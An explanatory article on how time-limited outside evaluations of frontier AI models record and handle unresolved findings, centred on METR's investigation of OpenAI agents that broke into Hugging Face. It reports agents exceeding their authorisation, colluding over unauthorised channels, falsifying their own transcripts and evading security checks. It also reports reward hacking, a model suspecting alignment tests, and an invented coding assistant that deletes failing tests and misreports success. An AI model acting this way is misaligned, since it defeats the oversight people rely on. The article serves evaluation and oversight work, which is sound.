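# How time-limited AI evaluations handle findings they cannot fully rate

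## Why time-limited evaluations end with open findings

A time-limited evaluation is a test or review of an AI system that ends on an agreed date, whether or not every question has been answered. Much of the outside testing of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, takes this form. A developer gives evaluators access to a new model days or weeks before release, the evaluators test it and report the results, and the developer releases the model. A finding is an evaluator's specific claim about a system's capability, behaviour or safeguards, together with the evidence for it. An open finding is one for which nobody has established, when the evaluation ends, whether the problem exists, how severe it is or whether it has been fixed.

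Open findings are a normal result of time-limited testing. Evaluators learn what to ask partly by testing, so some of their questions come up late. Meanwhile, the developer has to make a release decision using the evidence available at the time.

### Who tests, and for what

The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its staff test the model, partly to see whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. In-house testers usually know the system better than outsiders, but they work towards the same release date. The developer also decides when outsiders get access, what they may see and how many queries they may send.

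Outside evaluators tend to specialise, and their own capacity also limits testing. OpenAI described the outside testing of GPT-5.5 in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of safety practices at nine AI companies. Apollo Research tested whether the model schemes against its operators or deliberately underperforms. SecureBio tested its biological capabilities and Irregular its hacking ability, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for ways past its safeguards. According to OpenAI, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies loss of control and AI systems that do AI research, chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity and already had a longer collaboration with the company under way.

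Government institutes are the third party. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both tested GPT-5.5 for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. State bodies can draw on national security information that private evaluators lack. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year of work, listed four areas of testing: misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. It also cautioned that the science was too young for an independent test to certify a system as safe. The institute can instead offer developers evidence, some of which will be incomplete.

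### How long the windows are

The Future of Life Institute asks each company for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release. Companies answer by choosing a time range. The table combines the 2026 answers with those the institute recorded in 2025.

| Developer and model | Year of index | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2025 | over 2 weeks, at most 3 |
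| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | over 3 weeks, at most 5 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | 2025 | over 5 weeks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | over 2 weeks, at most 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | over 2 weeks, at most 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | none stated |

The companies reported these figures, and each is the longest time any evaluator had with the model, so others may have had far less. xAI reported the longest window but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot tell how they used the time. Google DeepMind's figure fell between the two editions, though this may be because a smaller update received a shorter test. The company told the institute that it regards Gemini 3.0 Pro, not 3.1 Pro, as its last new flagship under its safety framework.

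Some evaluation windows are much shorter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviews of a company's internal systems have run somewhat longer. In March 2026, METR described how one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with a four-week assessment window for all four companies, from 16 February to 16 March.

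Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) undertake to give their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The time needed depends on the risk and on the method and its novelty, but the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods.

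The same undertaking covers independent external evaluators, whom signatories must engage, with two exceptions. A signatory may go without them if its model counts as at least as safe as a reference model that already meets the Code's conditions. It may also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

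The longest windows that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in 2026 were at most 15 business days, so even the evaluator with the most time on either model had less than the 20 business days in the Code's example. That alone does not put a company in breach, because the Code requires adequate time and gives 20 days only as an illustration. Charnock and colleagues overstate this in one passage, where they write that the Code "requires" 20 days for most evaluations.

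How much fits into two or three weeks depends on the order of the work. The AI Security Institute set out three tiers of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks once staff have checked and reported the results.
- Manual work, in which staff tailor prompts and tools to the model and devise new attacks, takes one to two weeks.
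- Full red-teaming, in which domain experts probe the model and its safeguards in depth, can take several weeks, especially when it includes trials with human participants.

Doing all of this in sequence takes more than three weeks. Teams can overlap the stages, and the institute presented the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. Even so, the scheme helps explain why findings stay open. Surprising results are the reason to begin the slower work, but they tend to appear only when the quicker work is nearly done. Charnock and colleagues similarly conclude from published evaluation reports that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses and roughly gauge capabilities, but usually lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests.

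### Fixed, flexible and continuous duration

An obvious response is to change the end date or not set one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs for assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The paper is about reviews of internal systems, but most of its reasoning about deadlines applies equally to tests of a model before release.

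A fixed-duration assessment ends on an agreed date unless both sides extend it. Because the length is known in advance, the developer can set aside staff, security supervision and workspace, evaluators can plan their other work, and both may be more willing to take part. But they must choose the length before the evaluators understand the systems in detail, and if they choose too short a period, the evaluators run out of time before they can reach confident conclusions. Nobody outside the developer is watching between assessments, when it may be deploying new models internally, widening their access to tools or changing how it monitors them.

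A flexible-duration assessment ends when the evaluators have met criteria set in advance. They might have to complete a list of tests and document a conclusion, or gather enough evidence to answer each question with an agreed level of confidence. This gives them time to debug a test and run it again, but neither side knows at the outset what the work will cost, and they may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Without a clear stopping rule, a review can also drag on after it stops producing much, so the authors suggest setting a maximum length or requiring both sides to consent to any extension. There is still a gap after the assessment ends.

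In a continuous assessment, the evaluators stay on site. The authors compare this with nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Resident evaluators do not have to relearn the systems each time, and they can follow a repair to completion and check that it still works after later changes. However, both sides must commit people permanently, and the developer faces continuing security risks. Evaluators who work for years beside the people they assess may also lose some independence, so the authors propose that off-site colleagues periodically review their findings.

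Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with repeated flexible reviews as a stopgap where there are too few evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an external team ongoing access, but Charnock and colleagues could study only short engagements. Their case for continuous assessment therefore relies more on argument and on evidence from other industries than on results from AI companies. Continuous assessment would still leave some findings open, because they want a public report at least every quarter and some questions will be unsettled on each publication date. However, evaluators would still have access after publication and could keep working on those questions.

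The authors also argue that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from pursuing unexpected but important findings if doing so would delay planned work. For example, an evaluator with two days left and four planned tests still to run might notice something odd in a log. Investigating it could take both days and lead nowhere, and the final report would then lack four results that the developer expects. Mentioning it in a sentence and moving on would take almost no time. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the authors do not measure how often evaluators set such findings aside.

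Good preparation can make expected results easier to handle than unexpected ones. The AI Security Institute designs its tests, and even drafts its reports, before it receives a model, which spares staff many hurried decisions during the window. But there is no approved method for a result that nobody anticipated, so someone has to invent one in the time left.

An evaluation can be extended only if the company under review is willing. When METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI allowed two more visits, and the onsite work took six days instead of two.

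### Three kinds of open finding

Findings stay open for different reasons, and each calls for different work.

A finding may not be real, and evaluators may run out of time to check. Suppose a model solves nine of ten network-security exercises after an earlier version failed most of them. On the last afternoon, an evaluator suspects that a colleague left a file of answers in the test environment. Reading the logs would take three days, but access ends that evening.

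OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated the longest task, measured in human working time, that the model could be expected to complete. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If the evaluation had ended before the review, the higher figure would have been an open finding. Reassuring results can also be misleading, since a model may fail because it refuses a task or because the task is impossible to solve as set.

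An evaluator can confirm that a finding is real without knowing how severe it is. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a failing test and tells its user that everything passes. The log clearly shows this in two of 300 sessions, both with an unusual instruction. The evaluator has no time to learn whether the assistant would do the same in ordinary work, or in work where the damage would be serious.

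How severe a dangerous capability appears often depends on how much effort the tester can put in. In a hacking exercise run by the UK institute, which OpenAI cites, a tenfold increase in the amount of text that a model could process and generate raised performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still rising at the largest amount tested. Evaluators with a result like this know that the ability exists but not how far it extends, and OpenAI advises reporting it as a lower bound.

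The last kind of open finding is a real flaw with an untested repair. Suppose an evaluator shows that a developer's monitoring system misses one class of actions by AI agents. Two days before the evaluation ends, engineers change the system and tell the evaluator that they have solved the problem. Nobody does a retest, which would repeat the original test on the version that the developer has released or will release. The evaluator has then confirmed the flaw but has only the developer's word that the repair works.

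A finding can be open in more than one of these ways. For example, if engineers repair a suspected flaw before anyone has confirmed it, a clean retest proves little, because the test might have come out clean without the repair.

### What more days would not cure

Extra days help when an evaluator knows what to do and has the means to do it, as with reading the logs of the network exercises or repeating the monitoring test. Other findings stay open for reasons that more time would not change.

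One reason is lack of access. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate resources, and they doubt that one can replace another. An evaluator who can only send queries and read replies will find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Being able to inspect the model's internal workings improves the chances. Refusals pose a similar problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, the deepest access that OpenAI gave any evaluator of GPT-5.5 was to a version with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind went no further than switching off the filters. When a model that still has its refusal training declines a dangerous task, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model could have done the task, and another week of refusals will not settle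 the question. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved at all, even with the added days.

Both companies capped evaluators' queries, though at higher limits than ordinary customers have. Under a daily cap, each additional day allows more attempts. Better access can also save time, because evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can often estimate its performance from fewer runs.

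Evaluators may also test a different checkpoint, or saved version of a model, from the one that customers receive. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the tested version of Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the released one by very minor fine-tuning, or additional training, and that the summary it published with the model did not mention this. The changes may well have been harmless, but an evaluator who worked on the earlier version cannot confirm that.

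A longer window can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation, so evaluators who start earlier may test something further from the final product. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models to save time, but acknowledged that nobody had settled how similar a proxy must be. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI provided both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Having both lets evaluators check whether an early result still holds, if they still have days left when the final version arrives.

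Finally, a test may no longer distinguish between possible explanations because each would produce much the same result. If a model answers 98 of 100 laboratory questions correctly, the test cannot show whether the model is slightly better than a human expert or far better, and running it again will produce another score near 98. A high score is also hard to interpret when the questions are public and have entered the training data, because the model may have memorized the answers.

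A model that recognises a test is harder to evaluate. Apollo Research examined whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when good results might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that Apollo found clear signs in 52 per cent of these runs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it does not. More runs of the same kind would measure the 52 per cent more precisely but would not resolve that doubt. The evaluator needs a different test. A long window may leave time to build one, but much of the design work could be done before access begins.

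## How a report records what was and was not established

When an evaluation ends with an open finding, someone usually has to finish the work later, perhaps an engineer at the developer, another evaluator, or the same evaluator months later with a newer version of the model. That person needs to know exactly what the evaluator claimed, what evidence supported the claim and which checks were still missing. A sentence such as "the model sometimes behaved deceptively" is too vague to provide this information.

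METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a detailed example of how evaluators can record what they did and did not establish. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The team got more evidence on each of its three visits to OpenAI and had to revise the report substantially each time.

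### What the record contains

A usable record has separate entries for the claim, the version tested, the evidence, how much of the relevant data the evaluator saw, what the evaluator accepted on the developer's word, severity, confidence, and the test that would settle the question. The table shows these entries for the invented coding assistant example from earlier.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
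| Claim | The assistant deleted a failing test and told the user that all tests passed |
| Version tested | Checkpoint of 3 March, with the developer's standard instructions |
| Evidence | Complete logs of two sessions |
| Data seen | Software searched all 300 sessions; a person read 40 |
| Taken on the developer's word | The released version differs only in tone |
| Severity | Moderate if the behaviour needs an unusual instruction, high if it occurs in ordinary work |
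| Confidence | High that it happened in these two sessions, low that it happens in ordinary work |
| Test that would settle it | 1,000 sessions of ordinary work on the released version |

The claim covers only what the logs show. "The assistant is deceptive" would be a much broader claim, and no single test could confirm or refute it.

The meaning of a count depends on how much data the evaluator saw. In this example, the software may have overlooked some cases, so two is a minimum. If a person had carefully read all 300 sessions, two would be close to a full count.

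The entry for claims that rest on the developer's word matters if one of those claims turns out to be untrue. If the released version had also received new training on coding tasks, a later reader could see at once that the finding might not apply to it. METR shows which claims rest on the developer's word through the wording of individual sentences. For example, it writes that OpenAI "attested" that the records it shared were unredacted, and adds that the team noticed no evidence of redaction.

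Describing the test that would settle the question takes a few minutes on the last day, while the evaluator still remembers the set-up. The evaluator should also state in the entry which results would close the finding. Otherwise the developer could later run an easier test and treat a clean result as the answer.

Published guidance for outside reviews covers part of this list. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues want public reports to explain the scope, the findings and supporting evidence, the main limitations and uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. In their summary, they do not ask evaluators to grade the severity and confidence of each finding separately. They add that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible.

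AVERI, an organisation that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed standards for audits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework defines four AI Assurance Levels and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. If an audit carries a single level, readers still need to know how confident the auditors are in each finding, because the evidence can be strong on one question and weak on another.

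### Severity and confidence as separate grades

Severity is how much harm a finding would imply if it were true, and confidence is how strongly the evidence supports it. Evaluators should grade them separately because they require different responses.

Suppose an incomplete log suggests that an agent switched off its own monitoring. The evaluator has also confirmed, in every run, that the monitoring system records times in the wrong time zone. Losing the monitoring would be severe, but the evidence for it is weak, while the time-zone error is certain and minor. If the report gives each finding a single overall grade, both could be rated "medium", although the first needs an urgent test and the second a routine repair.

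A single grade also makes later changes hard to follow. An evaluator who doubts a serious finding may lower its grade for that reason. If another test then confirms the finding, readers can't tell from the grade how severe the evaluator thought it was. With separate grades for severity and confidence, the evaluator raises the confidence grade and changes the severity grade only if the new test also reveals something about the harm.

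The OpenAI investigation also recorded the importance of its evidence separately from its uncertainty. The team had AI models search the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. The models scored each relevant entry from 1 to 5 for how important or interesting it was, and justified the score. When the team paraphrased an agent's reasoning, it put angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of. It left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have given "a false sense of precision".

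The team used the 1-to-5 score to choose what to examine, not to grade severity. An entry could score 5 even if the team had misunderstood it, so each entry needed both a score and information about how well the team understood it.

Some apparent disagreements about the evidence come from the wording of the claim. METR reports that at least 20 per cent of the agents in its dataset clearly showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Some of its earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, because they used looser criteria and included other kinds of tampering. Readers cannot compare these figures without a record of what counted as a case.

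### What the team agreed to investigate

On 29 July 2026, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned about it
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour

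OpenAI asked for the last question. The others closely resemble questions in a proposal that METR had just published for investigating such incidents.

The report also lists what the team did not investigate. The team did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. Without this list, a reader might assume that the team had checked the repairs because the report did not criticise them.

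OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from 7 July or later. According to METR, OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day. The team had no mandate to check this. The end date had better support, because Hugging Face also reported cutting off access on 13 July and the transcripts were consistent with that.

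In its 91-page report, the team calls its answers to the seven questions "preliminary". The label reflects how quickly the team worked and how much its understanding changed along the way.

### Three visits and two corrections

| Visit | Evidence available | Main limitation the team recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, later about 285, and the full message records late on the last day | It could not draw confident conclusions |
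| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with more time to study them and the messages | The transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A small amount of activity was still missing |

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as how many there were. It chose the first 285 by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. A set chosen this way can show that something happened, but it is a poor guide to how common it was or what the other agents were doing. A simple search produced the larger set by finding agents that had used the main message board, an unauthorised channel for sharing information. The team knew the search rule and could test how complete the result was.

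After the first visit, the team proposed broader datasets to OpenAI but offered to proceed with the existing ones if the report described their limitations. OpenAI chose to keep the existing datasets, saying that the full data would take substantial additional time to reconstruct. On the next visit, the team estimated how much data was missing and included the problem in its revised draft. This led OpenAI to repeat the analysis, collect a more complete dataset and invite the team back.

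On its third and last visit, the team also discovered that it had misunderstood a basic term that kept appearing in the agents' messages. It had taken the term to mean a phase of a joint project, but the term was an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the others' work. Greenblatt, the main transcript analyst, wrote on X that the team did not learn this agent's story, or broadly how the agents had divided up their work, until that visit. The team reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the final day.

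METR explains the error in a footnote instead of correcting the name without comment. The footnote gives readers a reason to be cautious about other interpretations of the same messages, which were often hard to understand without their context.

A negative result also changed. An early search for deception had missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team later came across examples and designed a search for them, which found at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of falsification, about 7 per cent of the dataset. If the work had ended after the second visit, the report would have lacked one of its main findings. The count of 96 is a minimum because the new search also missed several known cases.

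### Estimating how much evidence was missing

The team used the message board to estimate how complete its set of transcripts was. Its copy of the board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The team drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If it could find most of these transcripts, it probably had the transcripts of most of the agents that mattered.

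On the second visit, 15 of the 100 sampled messages were about the attack, and the team found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It also sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of those. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the dataset contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity. By any of these estimates, the 285 transcripts were far from complete.

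The team repeated the exercise with a new sample on the third visit. This time an AI analyst traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that produced each one. METR believes that six more came from agents in the dataset, though the analyst could not find the actions that produced them. One message remained unexplained. The published table adds up to 101, so it may count one message twice, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

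From this test, METR draws two estimates:

- Agents in the dataset wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.
- The transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of those agents' activity on the board, because many have gaps or stop early.

Both figures apply only to the main message board between 7 and 13 July. The sample could not include messages that agents sent through other channels. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication on the internal system that hosted the board. METR found this estimate consistent with what it had seen but did not check it carefully. METR's searches suggested that channels outside that system carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. An agent that took part in the attack without using the board could appear only in the smaller set of 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected differently.

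The team also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts did not record this. An agent's work sometimes revealed the time, and the team used these known times to estimate the times of actions in between. To test the method, the team hid known times and tried to predict them. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was around 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of predictions were within five minutes.

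The method was less reliable in some places than those figures suggest. Known times tended to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches of transcript where estimation was easy. METR reports the worst prediction, which was about nine hours off, alongside the median and warns that some times in sparse stretches may be wrong by hours. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a further check, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

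### What the team could not rule out

METR uses "cannot rule out" in the everyday sense that something remains possible. The phrase alone does not show how likely that possibility is or how hard anyone looked for it, but METR usually gives that information nearby.

| Possibility | What the team found | How it judged the remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents changed the message records before OpenAI copied them | Attempts, but no successful ones | Unlikely, though agents had gained wider access by then |
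| Agents tampered with transcripts in subtler ways | No subtle cases | It would expect to see some intermediate cases, but highly successful tampering might leave no trace |
| Other models took part | At least the vast majority of agents came from two models | At most a small fraction of the activity |
| Agents tried harder to deceive people than the examples suggest | A few weak examples | It might have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few |
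| The AI models analysing the transcripts lied | No specific case | It was not confident that it would have noticed |

The team had much more reason to trust the message records than the AI analysts. It had looked for successful changes to the records, found none, and saw little reason for agents to make them, but it had no reliable way to catch the analysts lying.

The two possibilities would also need different tests. Transcripts from the days after 13 July, which the team did not have, could help show whether anyone altered the message records before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. To check the analysts, another team could repeat part of the work with a model from a different developer and have people read a random sample of the same transcripts. Recording only that neither possibility "can be ruled out" would leave the next evaluator to work out which tests to run.

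The team also barely used some of the results it had collected. It ran twelve searches over the full dataset but did not have time to read and incorporate much of the analysis from three, which concerned large joint projects, how agents organised themselves into teams, and attempts to evade automated security checks. METR discloses this and includes some examples from an earlier search on the last subject. If it had listed the three searches simply as completed, readers could have assumed that they found nothing.

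### The missing model and the AI analysts

The team could not query the internal research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told the team that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The team could therefore study what the agents had done and written, but could not test whether the model would do the same in a slightly different situation.

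This fell short of what METR had recommended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal METR published shortly before its work at OpenAI began. METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

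At OpenAI, the team obtained most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It could not run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope. Its investigation was close to the narrower one METR had described, so its answers about what happened are much firmer than anything it could say about why it happened.

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the work to AI analysts based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

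The analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious. When the team asked for a second look, a new analyst suggested that the original account may have been too harsh. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said the analysis was mostly "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysts.

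Greenblatt adds that the analysts were often overconfident and that each could read only a tiny fraction of the material. The team did its best to check the most important claims by hand. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but such a person could not have covered this much material before the work ended.

Readers need to know which claims a person checked and which rest on an AI summary. METR makes this clear in some places, for instance by writing that an "analysis agent claimed" something. It also warns that its report contains anecdotes the team could not fully verify, but does not always identify them. A confidence grade for each main finding would have made the warning easier to apply.

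### Redactions and independence

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Under the terms of the work, the evaluators could always describe their scope and access broadly, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe what was missing. If they could not agree and the missing information was important, the evaluators could tell readers so in the opening statement.

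The statement gives the evaluators' judgement of what mattered, and readers cannot check all of it. For example, the team first calculated that technical resets had erased about 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. It considered this too high and settled on 3 to 4 per cent, but OpenAI redacted the reasons. The redaction matters little here because either figure would leave the dataset largely complete. If the conclusion had depended on the difference, readers would have had to trust the team's estimate.

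OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the team's private version had more than a hundred. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. Readers can follow the argument but have less of the original text to check the team's interpretation against.

Evaluators cannot always publish such a statement. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring by METR and Redwood Research between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not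 verified the fixes. Readers of the summary know that the fixes were not retested, but they have no similar way of knowing whether the redactions left out something important.

Charnock and colleagues propose stricter terms, under which developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. The Hugging Face report meets the last condition, but OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information was much broader than they recommend.

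Critics of the investigation are concerned about its terms and scope as well as the redactions. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms, confined the work to the single week of the attack and let the researchers in for only a few days. The investigation formally covered 18 days, but nearly all the evidence came from the last seven, so the single-week description is close to what happened in practice.

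Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI's own report described agents gaining full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. These events came after the chosen end date, so METR's team could not investigate them. The team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope, so they could not give readers an independent check of the company's account.

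An evaluator who depends on the developer for access may also hesitate to criticise it. The developer decides whether to invite outsiders after the next incident, and which ones. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free computing, and it says its work relies on strong relationships with companies.

In a footnote, the authors say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also note that OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions openly and provided more data when they asked, which they regard as a strong precedent.

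The footnote concedes part of the criticism, because readers cannot tell which passages the authors softened or left out. But there is some evidence that the conclusions did not simply follow OpenAI's account. According to The Decoder, the company first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, and Platformer corrected its earlier coverage as a result. The report also includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, such as the scale of the agents' cooperation.

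The strongest part of the objection to the terms concerns which questions the team could investigate. Within the agreed scope, the team could obtain more data, change its mind and publish its doubts, but it could not follow the agents past 13 July or examine whether OpenAI's fixes would work, even if the evidence gave it reason to.

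## How to put numbers on an incomplete test

A short test with no failures is still evidence that the model doesn't fail often, because a model that did would probably have failed at least once. The number of runs determines the lowest failure rate the test can rule out. Evaluators can calculate that rate before access begins, which helps them avoid using their limited time on questions they can't answer within it.

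### What a clean result excludes

If a model fails in a proportion p of runs, and the result of one run does not affect another, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean series would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
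|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Above about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Ten clean runs are compatible with a model that fails one time in four. The last row applies to the invented coding assistant from earlier, whose evaluator proposed testing 1,000 ordinary sessions. If all 1,000 were clean, the assistant could still misreport its work in up to 0.3 per cent of sessions. With a million sessions a day, that would be up to 3,000 false reports.

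A published zero therefore means little without the number of runs behind it. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0 per cent. Even zero in ten cases would be enough to suggest an improvement on 48 per cent. But zero in 20 cases would allow a true rate of up to 14 per cent, while zero in 500 would allow only up to 0.6 per cent.

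The bound also applies only to the kind of task tested. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software the target relies on. Both results can be correct because the tests were different.

Independence is the assumption that evaluators most often break, usually by repeating the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that the model always passes or always fails adds almost no information about other tasks. Suppose 300 clean runs consist of 50 tasks with six runs each.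 If the six runs on each task always agree, the evaluator has in effect 50 observations, and the upper bound is about 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

AISI's network-attack tests show how wide the uncertainty is when a model sometimes succeeds. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

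For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. Three or more successes would occur only about 2.5 per cent of the time if the true rate were 7 per cent, as would three or fewer if it were 65 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to AISI's other published counts.

| Model and range | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
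| GPT-5.5, first published count, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later published count, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The two counts for GPT-5.5 come from different publications. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), reporting AISI's first results, gives 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 3 of 10 and does not mention the earlier figure. AISI may have tested a different version, because a caption in a later Decoder article labels the model in AISI's newer chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", although AISI's own text calls it GPT-5.5. Either way, the two intervals overlap almost completely, so a decision that depends on whether the count was 2 or 3 needs a larger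 test.

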